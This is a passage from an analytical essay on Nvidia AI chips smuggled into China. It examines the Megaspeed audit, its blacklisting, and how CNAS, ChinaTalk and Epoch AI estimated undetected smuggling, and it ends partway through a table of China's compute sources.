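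Some of the gap could also come from timing. Stanciuc reports that, according to Malaysian records, at least 17,544 GB300 chips, a newer Blackwell model, arrived in November 2025. Bloomberg's total runs to the end of that month. If Nvidia's count stopped earlier, the late arrivals would explain about a third of the gap and leave roughly 32,500 chips unexplained. Nvidia has not published the end date of its count.

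### Smuggled, stored or miscounted

US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Bloomberg also found a Chinese company that used the same branding as Megaspeed and advertised jobs near a Shanghai site that involved working on restricted Nvidia chips. This suggests that someone connected with Megaspeed was running such chips in China, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed imported them. Thairath Online notes that Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers. Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations so far.

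The missing chips could have been in warehouses. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to make such purchases harder. A company rushing to beat a deadline could easily buy more servers than it had room or electricity to run. Senator Cotton's office (2025), summarising a press investigation, says that US officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

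Storage is expensive, though. At Epoch AI's central price for a B200, 50,000 chips would cost

50,000 × $37,500 ≈ $1.9 billion.

If the chips last four years, leaving them in boxes for six months wastes an eighth of their working lives, worth about $230 million. Megaspeed might have accepted that loss if it expected never to get another chance to buy. But most of its Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months by December 2025, and the temptation to sell such valuable hardware grows the longer it sits idle.

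The missing chips could also be the result of a counting error. Bloomberg combined import records from two countries, so a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear twice. Blackwells are also easy to miscount because Nvidia sells a "superchip" that holds two of them, which could appear as one unit on one list and two on another. Neither mistake has been reported, but an outsider can't rule them out without the shipment records.

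These explanations can all be partly right. For example, 17,500 chips might have arrived after the count and another 20,000 might have been in storage, leaving 12,500 that smugglers took to China. Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled, from zero to all 50,000, is reasonable given how little information is public.

### What an audit can establish

Nvidia has described the results of its checks in several ways. In October 2025 it said its visits showed Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud", according to MEXC. In mid-November it said the chips were "where they are supposed to be". In mid-December, after more visits to warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang has since said Nvidia "counted every one", Grunewald reports.

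"Substantially all" could cover a lot of missing chips when the total is 136,000:

| Share identified | Chips still missing | H100e if all were B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,360 | 3,400 |
| 95% | 6,800 | 17,000 |
| 90% | 13,600 | 34,000 |

Even the 5% gap would be larger than any case on Epoch AI's list except Supermicro and Megaspeed itself. Nvidia could clear this up by publishing how many chips it found in the warehouses. Bloomberg asked whether the number of stored chips matched the number outstanding, and Nvidia declined to say.

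Some of the chips that Nvidia did count are also in doubt. It told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If Nvidia counted an average share of the 86,000 chips at each of those two, another 21,500 would be unaccounted for. The real number could be much smaller, because the sites probably differ in size and an operator that let a hall through an intermediary may not know who owns the servers in it. Nvidia declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators or the audit was wrong.

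A reliable audit needs a complete list of serial numbers for the chips that Megaspeed received. Inspectors would then read the serial numbers electronically from working machines, because a label on a box is weak evidence. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the company's auditors saw replicas. Nvidia may not have had the complete list. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, and that individual chips are much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers.

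If Nvidia did match all 136,000 serial numbers in December 2025, Megaspeed's contribution to smuggling up to then should be close to zero, though the chips could still have gone to China in 2026. A failed audit would give investigators a list of missing serial numbers, which would be very useful if any of them turned up in a Chinese data centre, but it would not show that the missing chips were in China.

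Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the result, which gives outsiders a reason to want an audit by someone other than Nvidia.

### Deliveries after Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia and a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) both say that the company put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) says Teter told Congress that he directed the company in October 2025 to block sales to Megaspeed. The two dates could both be right if there were two orders, though nobody has said so publicly.

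The GB300s arrived after both dates. They were worth about $787 million, or nearly $45,000 each, and made up about 13% of all the chips Megaspeed is known to have imported. At 72 chips to a rack, they would fill about 240 two-ton racks, which Jensen Huang had said were easy to keep track of. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, but a shipment this large is hard to explain as spares.

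Teter indicated in his interview that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia about the block on Alice Huang's network. If so, they could have kept filling orders. Another possible explanation is that Megaspeed placed the orders before June and received them months later.

The delivery is good evidence that Nvidia's sales ban did not work. It is not evidence of smuggling, because the records show the chips entering Malaysia, where Megaspeed said it operated. It also suggests that Nvidia had poor information about what its partners were shipping, which makes it more plausible that the sales count was incomplete.

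### What the blacklisting says

On 23 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. US companies now need a licence to sell them anything covered by the export regulations. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) says that officials will review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

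The bureau cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of powerful chips to buyers or purposes it had not approved, according to the filing reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The bureau gave no number of chips in that sentence and, as Bot Mutiny points out, did not say in the rule that a diversion had occurred. The regulations allow the government to list a company because it has already been involved in harmful activity or because there is a significant risk that it will be, and the bureau cited the risk.

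The weaker wording doesn't clear Megaspeed. Officials may prefer it during a criminal investigation because it commits prosecutors to less. The joint statement says the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. It also says the department's agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal case, but the statement refers only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

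No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations connected with server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

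The listing is some evidence that chips were diverted, because several departments with access to intelligence judged the risk significant, but it does not show whether 500 chips or 50,000 went to China.

### Most of the chips may have been rented

If Nvidia's audit was right about the 86,000 chips, at least 63% of Megaspeed's imports were still in Southeast Asia in late 2025. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion worth of chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. According to MEXC, the Times found that the chips went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve Chinese clients remotely.

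This arrangement gives Chinese companies computing power, but the chips are not smuggled. An analyst who counted everything that Megaspeed bought as smuggled would get a very large number. If half the chips were B200s and the rest were H100s or H200s, the total would be

68,000 × 2.5 + 68,000 × 1 = 238,000 H100e,

which is more than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole country. Epoch AI's figure for the 50,000 missing chips is 111,000 H100e, and the correct figure is zero if they were all in warehouses. The difference between the highest and lowest of these is larger than the whole Supermicro case, and it depends entirely on where one company kept its hardware.

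The rentals may still have broken US rules. They were generally legal only if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. US investigators have been examining whether Megaspeed is Chinese in practice. C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. New York Times reporters found only two employees at its Singapore office, and Grunewald says they were told that most of its directors were based in China. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, exporters would have needed a licence for every controlled chip they sent it after the headquarters rule took effect in November 2023. Nearly all of its purchases could then have been illegal, even if no chips entered mainland China.

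### The report of 240,000 chips

Alice Huang is the former executive in The Information's report of at least $7.5 billion in shipments and about 240,000 banned chips moved into China. According to Tom's Hardware, the network in that report extends beyond Megaspeed and centres on Shanghai Century Litong, a Chinese server rental company.

The two numbers are consistent, since they imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, which is plausible for H100s and H200s sold inside servers. This is only a weak check, because someone could have calculated one number from the other.

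The sources are two people who know Alice Huang. They may have seen shipping documents, or they may be repeating what she told them, and she could have had commercial reasons to exaggerate. According to Stanciuc, Teter told a White House official that Huang was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she claimed. The remark is weak evidence because it came from a company trying to distance itself from her, but it suggests one way the figure could be too high.

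The bigger problem with using the 240,000 figure is its possible overlap with Megaspeed's chips. The Information also cites people familiar with a related Chinese company, who said that Megaspeed either rented its chips out remotely or shipped them into China, but gave no breakdown. The figure could therefore include chips that Nvidia found in Malaysia. The table shows how much this overlap matters.

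| Assumption | Chips that entered China |
|---|---|
| None of Megaspeed's chips are in the 240,000 | 240,000 |
| The 240,000 include the 86,000 that Nvidia accounted for | 154,000 |
| They include all 136,000 Megaspeed imports, and none of those left Southeast Asia | 104,000 |

The first row assumes that the report is correct. The other two assume that the sources treated rented chips as if they had moved to China. Even in the last row, more than 100,000 chips would have had to come through other companies. The table can't correct for a more basic error, such as a guess by a source.

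The middle figure is larger than the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 chips for all smuggling in 2024, although the network operated for longer than a year. If all 240,000 chips were H100s or H200s and all of them reached China, they would equal 36% of Epoch AI's central estimate and 83% of the lower bound of its 90% interval. If the report is right, either one network accounted for a large share of all smuggling or the total is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate. But the report relies on two people's word and may be wrong, so it is too early to choose between these explanations.

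### Servers listed in China

Chinese central bank records provide evidence that doesn't depend on those two people. i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026) relays a Reuters investigation that found companies linked to Huang had raised finance against up to 764 AI servers and modules in China. Century Litong accounted for up to 512 of the servers, worth about $200 million, in leasing deals between May and December 2024. Most of those deals placed the equipment at a large computing centre in Shanghai.

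The records do not show whether the servers held banned chips, or how and when they entered the country. Their declared value offers a clue. It works out at

$200 million ÷ 512 ≈ $390,000 per server.

At Epoch AI's central price estimates, a server with eight H100s would cost about $280,000, and one with eight H20s about $170,000 if the rest of the machine cost the same. The declared value is too high for ordinary H20 servers and would fit H100 servers sold at a grey-market mark-up. But Century Litong could have bought H800 servers legally in 2023 and leased them a year later, and a borrower has a reason to declare a high value for its collateral.

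Few if any of the chips in these 512 servers could be among the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's audit, because Megaspeed bought most of its chips in the spring of 2025, after the leasing deals. They could be among the wider network's 240,000 chips. If every server and module in the records held eight chips, the records would cover about 6,100 chips, or 2.5% of the 240,000.

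## How researchers estimate undetected smuggling

Three groups have published models of unreported smuggling. The think tank CNAS modelled 2024. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, and Epoch AI estimated 660,000 H100e for the same period.

Researchers use two kinds of calculation. One multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of smuggled chips each one sells. The other divides the compute in known diversion cases by the detection rate, the fraction of all smuggled compute that prosecutors or journalists have uncovered. As Epoch AI points out, every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so in theory the two calculations should roughly agree.

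The inputs are very uncertain, so all three groups run Monte Carlo simulations. The researcher chooses a range for each input, and a computer repeats the calculation many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case) with random values from those ranges. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval covers the central 90% of results. This shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the answer, but it doesn't correct for a range that the researcher has set too high or too low.

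### CNAS's guess for 2023

In October 2023 Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. They had little evidence. Reporters had found an underground market in Shenzhen that dealt in small quantities, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone with four H100s.

One group of researchers used a simulation to estimate how many chips smugglers could get with a concerted effort. They estimated thousands to tens of thousands a year, though plausible assumptions gave results from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. As a check, they calculated that the top of that range would be about 4% of all the AI chips made worldwide in 2025. They concluded only that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

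The simulation covered two ways of smuggling chips on a large scale. *AI chip smuggling into China*, from IAPS, where Grunewald works, also describes two, one of which involves many shell companies each buying a small quantity from distributors. The 2025 CNAS model uses a similar division.

### CNAS's model for 2024

By June 2025, journalists had reported enough about smuggling for researchers to try to estimate its scale. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

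Most of that comes from small sellers. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 of them in July 2024, and Grunewald and Fist's own searches suggested a similar number. They thought the true number could be half that, because some sellers may have had no chips or run several shops under different names, or double, because the largest sellers may not have advertised. They settled on a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

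When a range covers such large multiples, the natural midpoint is on a log scale, where it is as many times bigger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top:

√(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5 sellers

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips per seller per year

75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

The model also includes a second route, in which a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips openly and sends some of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. The upper limit on purchases reflects their view that a front company would try to avoid press coverage, which bigger orders had attracted. The midpoints give

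3.16 × 31,600 × 0.63 ≈ 63,000 chips.

The researchers gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024 and a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that this account of smuggling is wrong. In most runs, the total is near the small sellers' 118,000 chips, and the runs with both routes help raise the median to about 140,000.

#### How much each seller moves

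Uncertainty about the volume per seller affects the estimate much more than uncertainty about the number of sellers. The top of the range for volume per seller is 59 times the bottom, compared with about four times for the number of sellers.

Grunewald and Fist's own tally of press reports gives an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year, and they made this the bottom of their range. If it were the true average, the total would be

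75.5 × 204 ≈ 15,400 chips,

or about an eighth of the midpoint figure. Their reason for going higher is that reporters had also found single orders for thousands of chips, and a few sellers of that size would raise the average a great deal. This is a fair argument, but it means that the central estimate depends on large sellers about whom very little is known. They acknowledge that reporters are more likely to pick up on large orders, which would make the typical seller look bigger than it is.

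Sellers may also buy from each other, and the calculation does not correct for chips that are sold more than once. If a third of the chips they sell go to other sellers, the total of 118,000 includes only about 79,000 different chips.

Grunewald and Fist say they probably underestimate how hard smuggling is, because they looked for ways it could succeed rather than ways it could fail. They describe their result as an extrapolation from known cases.

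The cloud-company route looks more important now than it did when Grunewald and Fist wrote. The two largest known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, both resemble it, and the buyers' orders were about as large as Grunewald and Fist assumed. But most of those purchases appear to date from 2025, so a 20% chance may have been about right for 2024.

### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

ChinaTalk took the CNAS median for 2024 and counted it as 140,000 H100e. Aqib Zakaria, its analyst, then built a similar simulation for 2025 that allowed for the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell chips and new reports of smuggling. This gave 312,000 H100e for the year:

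140,000 + 312,000 = 452,000 H100e

Prosecutors announced the Supermicro case while Zakaria was working on his estimate. In response, he raised his lower bound on smuggling, which increased his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTalk presents this as a sign of how much a new data point can change the estimate.

One case raised the model's estimate by 30%, which should worry anyone who uses the model. The simulation was already meant to cover undetected smuggling, so finding some of it should change the estimate only if the case is larger than expected. The Supermicro case was larger than expected. Epoch AI estimates that it involved about 141,000 H100e in total, more than half of what ChinaTalk had estimated for all smuggling that year. But another case of that size could change the estimate just as much.

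ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the two years, about 194,000 to 1.3 million, is also wider than it should be if the years are independent. It seems to come from adding the ends of the two yearly intervals:

17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500

780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000

The true total would be near the bottom of ChinaTalk's interval only if smuggling was near the bottom of its range in both years. That is less likely than smuggling being that low in a single year, unless the same mistake affects both estimates. Some mistakes, such as a wrong count of sellers, would affect both, so the right interval is probably only somewhat narrower than ChinaTalk's.

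### Epoch AI's estimate from sellers

Epoch AI uses both kinds of calculation. For sellers in 2024 it takes over CNAS's ranges, and then allows for chips that never pass through a seller whom a reporter could find, for example because the final user arranged the import itself. Epoch AI thinks that 82% of smuggled chips go through visible middlemen, with a 90% interval of 57 to 96%. Applied to the midpoints above, this gives

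118,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips.

The ends of that interval would give answers of about 207,000 and 123,000. The 82% is a judgement, which Epoch AI supports by noting that all the diversion cases known so far involved middlemen and that sellers inside China have no legal reason to hide. But journalists would find schemes without middlemen hardest to uncover, so their absence from the known cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

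Epoch AI also changes the simulation so that a shared factor moves the whole market up or down and individual sellers vary around it. Giving every seller the same average volume, picked at random in each run, would make the range of totals unrealistically wide because all 75 sellers would be large or small at once. Picking a separate volume for each seller would make the range too narrow because the high and low values would largely cancel out.

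This affects the median as well as the range. Suppose volumes follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large multiples, and that 95% of sellers fall between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The median seller moves 1,565 chips, but a few very large sellers raise the mean to about 2,700. In a market of 75 independent sellers there will nearly always be some large ones, so the total comes out near

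75 × 2,700 ≈ 200,000 chips

instead of 118,000. Epoch AI's compromise should land somewhere between the two. Anyone who thinks 118,000 is too high or too low therefore has to ask how alike the sellers are, as well as how big they are.

There was less reporting on the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much bigger sellers during the H20 ban, with 40,000 chips a year as the 99th percentile, to account for a company called Gate of the Era. The company's reported sales of nearly $400 million in three months come to about 9,500 chips, or 38,000 a year, if each chip sold for the roughly $42,000 that Epoch AI's figures for that period imply.

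The seller calculation gives about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper bound is high because some runs combine many sellers with a large volume per seller.

### Epoch AI's estimate from known cases

The other calculation starts from the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Allowing for chips that may never have reached China brings this down to about 190,000, at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI then assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate overall (90% interval 61 to 94%):

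190,000 × 0.8 ≈ 152,000 H100e

The last step is to divide by the detection rate. The table below illustrates this with fixed values for simplicity, whereas Epoch AI's code varies all the inputs at once.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
| 24.5% | 620,000 |
| 60% | 253,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone could account for nearly all of that range, and Epoch AI calls it the biggest source of uncertainty in this half of the model.

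If the central estimate of 620,000 H100e is right and the known cases account for 152,000, about 468,000 remain undiscovered. After the same discounts, the Supermicro case accounts for about 85,000 H100e. Accounting for the rest would therefore take five or six unreported schemes of that size, nearly 50 the size of the Aperia case, or some mixture. Fifty medium-sized schemes in two years seem more plausible than six huge ones, because a huge one needs a buyer who can order billions of dollars' worth of servers without attracting notice, although Company-1 seems to have done this for quite a while.

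### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median estimate of about 25% on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these crimes closer to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because of the financial fraud involved.

It also gives a reason to expect a fairly high detection rate. Investigators can detect a shipment years after it was made, whereas customs officers can only intercept it in transit. If a company is caught after two years of smuggling, its records may reveal everything it shipped before. This seems to have happened in the Supermicro case.

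There are several reasons to be careful with the comparison, and they don't all point in the same direction.

Detection rates for fraud may measure the share of offenders caught, while Epoch AI needs the share of smuggled compute detected. If there were 2 schemes of 100,000 chips each and 200 schemes of 1,000 each, and investigators found one large scheme and 20 small ones, they would have found 10% of the schemes (21 of 202) but 30% of the chips (120,000 of 400,000). If large schemes are easier to find, a rate based on offenders is too low, and dividing the number of detected chips by it makes the estimated total too high.

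On the other hand, a tax authority has legal powers over the people it investigates. Grunewald and Fist write that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what the Bureau of Industry and Security can investigate inside China. They also cite a report that the bureau had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. They contrast this with Russia, where researchers traced smuggled chips through military hardware that Ukrainian soldiers had collected. Researchers have no similar supply of servers from Chinese data centres. This suggests a lower detection rate than for tax evasion, although sellers in China, unlike tax evaders, do advertise.

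The detection rate must also depend on how much time has passed. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the bureau's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the public indictment, and other investigations may still be secret. By April 2026, investigators had had much less time to find smuggling from late 2025 than from early 2024. Using a single rate for both years therefore probably understates smuggling in 2025 relative to 2024.

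#### Two different upper bounds

Epoch AI's text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote looks like the better guide to what the model actually does, because the midpoint of 10 and 60% on a log scale is

√(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.245,

which matches the median exactly. The same calculation with 80% gives 28%.

The difference matters to someone who thinks smuggling is small, because it changes the low end of the estimate. In the illustration above, a detection rate of 80% means that about 190,000 H100e reached China, and a rate of 60% means about 253,000. The high end stays the same, since both versions use 10% as the lowest detection rate.

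#### Checking the rate against the sellers

The estimate from sellers doesn't use a detection rate, so it offers a partial check. If sellers moved 700,000 H100e and the known cases are worth 152,000, the detection rate is

152,000 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 22%,

close to the 25% that Epoch AI assumed. This is mildly reassuring. But the ends of the seller estimate, 230,000 and 2.3 million, imply rates of 66% and 7%, so the check rules out hardly anything that Epoch AI had not already ruled out.

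A better way to estimate the detection rate would be to compare two lists of smuggled servers. Suppose investigators used Chinese leasing records to identify 500 smuggled servers, and found that 125 of them also appeared in US cases. If the two lists were independent, this would suggest that US cases cover about a quarter of all smuggled servers. Matching servers across the lists requires serial numbers or something equally specific, and the leasing records known so far don't even show whether the servers held banned chips.

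### How Epoch AI combines the two

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly taking a random result from each and averaging them. It gives more weight to the estimate based on known cases because indictments contain specific quantities. That estimate has a median of about 530,000, and the other has a median of about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, even though a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000 because the lower estimate has more weight.

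This happens because both distributions are skewed, with a long tail of very high values. Take a simpler case in which each method gives 300,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million with equal probability, so that both medians are 600,000. There are nine equally likely pairs of results, and their averages, in thousands, are

300, 450, 450, 600, 750, 750, 900, 900, 1,200.

The median rises to 750,000 because a high result from one method raises the average by more than a low result lowers it. The range also narrows because an average of 300,000 now requires a low result from both methods, which happens in one case out of nine instead of one in three.

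Epoch AI acknowledges both effects, and a simple calculation shows roughly how large they are. If the two estimates are independent and lognormal, and the one based on known cases gets 60% of the weight (a guess), the combined median is about 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of about 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly what Epoch AI reports. Averaging the same estimates on a log scale would give a median of about 590,000. The choice of average therefore adds around 70,000 H100e to the headline figure, more than any single alleged case except Supermicro and Megaspeed.

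The narrower range is a bigger problem, because it is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, and they are partly related. Both estimates use the same five press deals, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. If Epoch AI has overestimated the share of B200s, both estimates are too high. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same 60% weight would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The correct interval is presumably between that one and Epoch AI's published interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the published interval is probably a little too narrow at both ends.

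Epoch AI also divides its yearly totals into quarters. For 2024, it assigns about 18% of the smuggling to the first quarter and 33% to the last, based on Nvidia's H100 production three months earlier. For 2025, it bases the split on the periods before, during and after the H20 ban. Because this timing is assumed, a jump in the quarterly estimates during the ban is not evidence that the ban increased smuggling.

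### The estimates side by side

The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come mostly from Epoch AI's comparison, which lists the CNAS median as 136,000 chips rather than the rounded 140,000.

| Model | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds, perhaps low thousands | Not given |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
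| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2024 | 140,000, from CNAS | 140,000 |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
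| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

(The medians for single years don't add up exactly to the medians for both, because of the skew. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is an exception, since it is a simple sum.)

Most of the gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI comes from 2025, where Epoch AI's figure is 54% higher in H100e. Epoch AI counts about 30% more chips that year. It also assumes that about half of them were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk's numbers imply about 30%, and this makes the average chip roughly 19% more powerful:

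1.30 × 1.19 ≈ 1.54

Epoch AI has decent evidence for its chip mix, because Blackwells feature heavily in the Financial Times investigation and in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. But all three concern large operations from mid-year or later, and small sellers may still have been dealing mainly in H100s.

### How much their agreement is worth

The medians for 2024 are close, and each group's median for the whole period falls well inside the other's interval. It may therefore seem that several teams separately reached about the same answer.

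These estimates aren't independent, though. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI's estimate from sellers uses CNAS's ranges for both the number of sellers and the volume, and Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their feedback. All three groups rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. The main exception is the half of Epoch AI's model that uses known cases, but it depends on the borrowed detection rate.

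A single error could therefore affect all of them. The Wall Street Journal was in contact with only 25 of its 70 sellers. If those 25 were the only ones with real chips, the same calculation gives

25 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 48,000 chips

for 2024, a third of the figure above. All three models would be too high for that year, and they would still agree with one another.

The 2024 figure has two outside checks, both weak. The online listings that Grunewald and Fist found imply a stock of about 100,000 chips, but sellers may have exaggerated. A Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. This was one person's guess, though a founder shopping for chips may have had a good sense of the market.

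The forecasting record also gives little reason for confidence. Fist and Grunewald's estimate for 2024 grew elevenfold between their two papers. The later figure was still within the range they had considered plausible, but that range ran from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, so falling within it is only weak evidence of accuracy.

### A check from trade records

The most independent evidence so far came out in September 2026. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

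Smuggling would explain the gap well. Importing a controlled chip generally breaks no law in China, so an importer can describe it honestly to Chinese customs. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to lie, because Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US AI chips since 2025. For example, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers being shipped through Malaysia from one Asian country to another, with paperwork that listed them as electric components.

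If a whole server costs 38% more than its chips, as in the breakdown of one H100 server, the gap is worth

$3.2 billion ÷ $35,300 ≈ 91,000 H100s, or 91,000 H100e

$3.2 billion ÷ $51,750 ≈ 62,000 B200s, or 155,000 H100e.

If Chinese importers declared grey-market prices, the numbers could be as little as half of these.

This is between a seventh and a quarter of Epoch AI's total for the same two years, before adjusting for prices. If most of the chips went directly from Malaysia to the mainland, Epoch AI's median is too high. Traders told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers to Hong Kong first and then across the border to Shenzhen. If most smugglers did this, the direct route could easily be a small part of the trade, which would be consistent with Epoch AI's total.

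The gap also has innocent explanations. Customs agencies often record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the country to which they are first sent. China could therefore record a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Many servers also contain no controlled chips. C4ADS searched trade records and found only $13.4 million worth of controlled chips, though its search would miss chips shipped under false descriptions. So smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but the figure is not a count of smuggled goods.

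Even so, this comparison is a valuable addition because it doesn't depend on what sellers told reporters or on a guess about the detection rate. Similar comparisons for Hong Kong, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam would help show whether the missing trade adds up to roughly Epoch AI's total.

### What has changed since April 2026

None of the three groups seems to have replaced its estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of its work that runs to November 2026, still gives a median of 660,000. On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI also added its smuggling estimates to its data on who owns the world's AI chips. A later study that takes its figure for China's Nvidia chips from that data will include the same smuggling estimate, so it won't independently confirm it.

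More cases have become public since then. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covers one of the larger press investigations, and there have been new indictments in the United States and Taiwan. Adding each new case to the 660,000 would usually be a mistake, because Epoch AI's total already includes smuggling that nobody had found by April 2026, and the new cases from before 2026 may be part of it. The $300 million Lui case, for example, accounts for at most 20,000 H100e. If the true total is 620,000, the case raises the share that investigators have found from about 24.5% to 28% without changing the total.

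The report that one network moved 240,000 chips into China, which relies on two people's word, is too big to absorb so easily. If it is true, and none of those chips are in Epoch AI's cases, the known total rises to

152,000 + 240,000 = 392,000 H100e,

which would be 63% of 620,000. That is above the footnote's upper bound for the detection rate. Epoch AI would then have to accept either that investigators and journalists find much more than it assumed, or that the total is well above its median.

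The models also stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it is unclear whether smuggling rose or fell after that. The H20 ban had pushed smuggling up in 2025. By April 2026, the rules on legal sales were looser, at least on paper, and the authorities had broken up several large operations. Both changes should reduce smuggling, but legal chips were slow to arrive, and buyers who had expected them may have gone back to the grey market.

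SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China offers a rough comparison. It would be about 1.15 million H100e if all the chips were H100s. If smugglers had kept up Epoch AI's central rate for 2025 until the end of November 2026, the total would be

660,000 + 480,000 × 11/12 = 1.1 million H100e.

The match is probably partly luck. Blackwell chips do more computing per kilowatt than H100s, so if many of the chips were B200s, the SemiAnalysis figure implies a total well above 1.15 million. In that case either smuggling sped up in 2026 or Epoch AI's estimate for the earlier years is too low.

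## What share of China's AI compute was smuggled

By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips provided 16% of the AI compute that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025, and 25% of the AI compute inside China. Epoch AI puts the share at roughly a third. Different estimates of how many chips were smuggled explain less than a third of the gap between 16% and Epoch AI's figure. The rest comes from dividing by different totals for compute.

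### ChinaTalk's count of the whole

ChinaTalk added up every route by which Chinese companies get compute.

| Source | H100e | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
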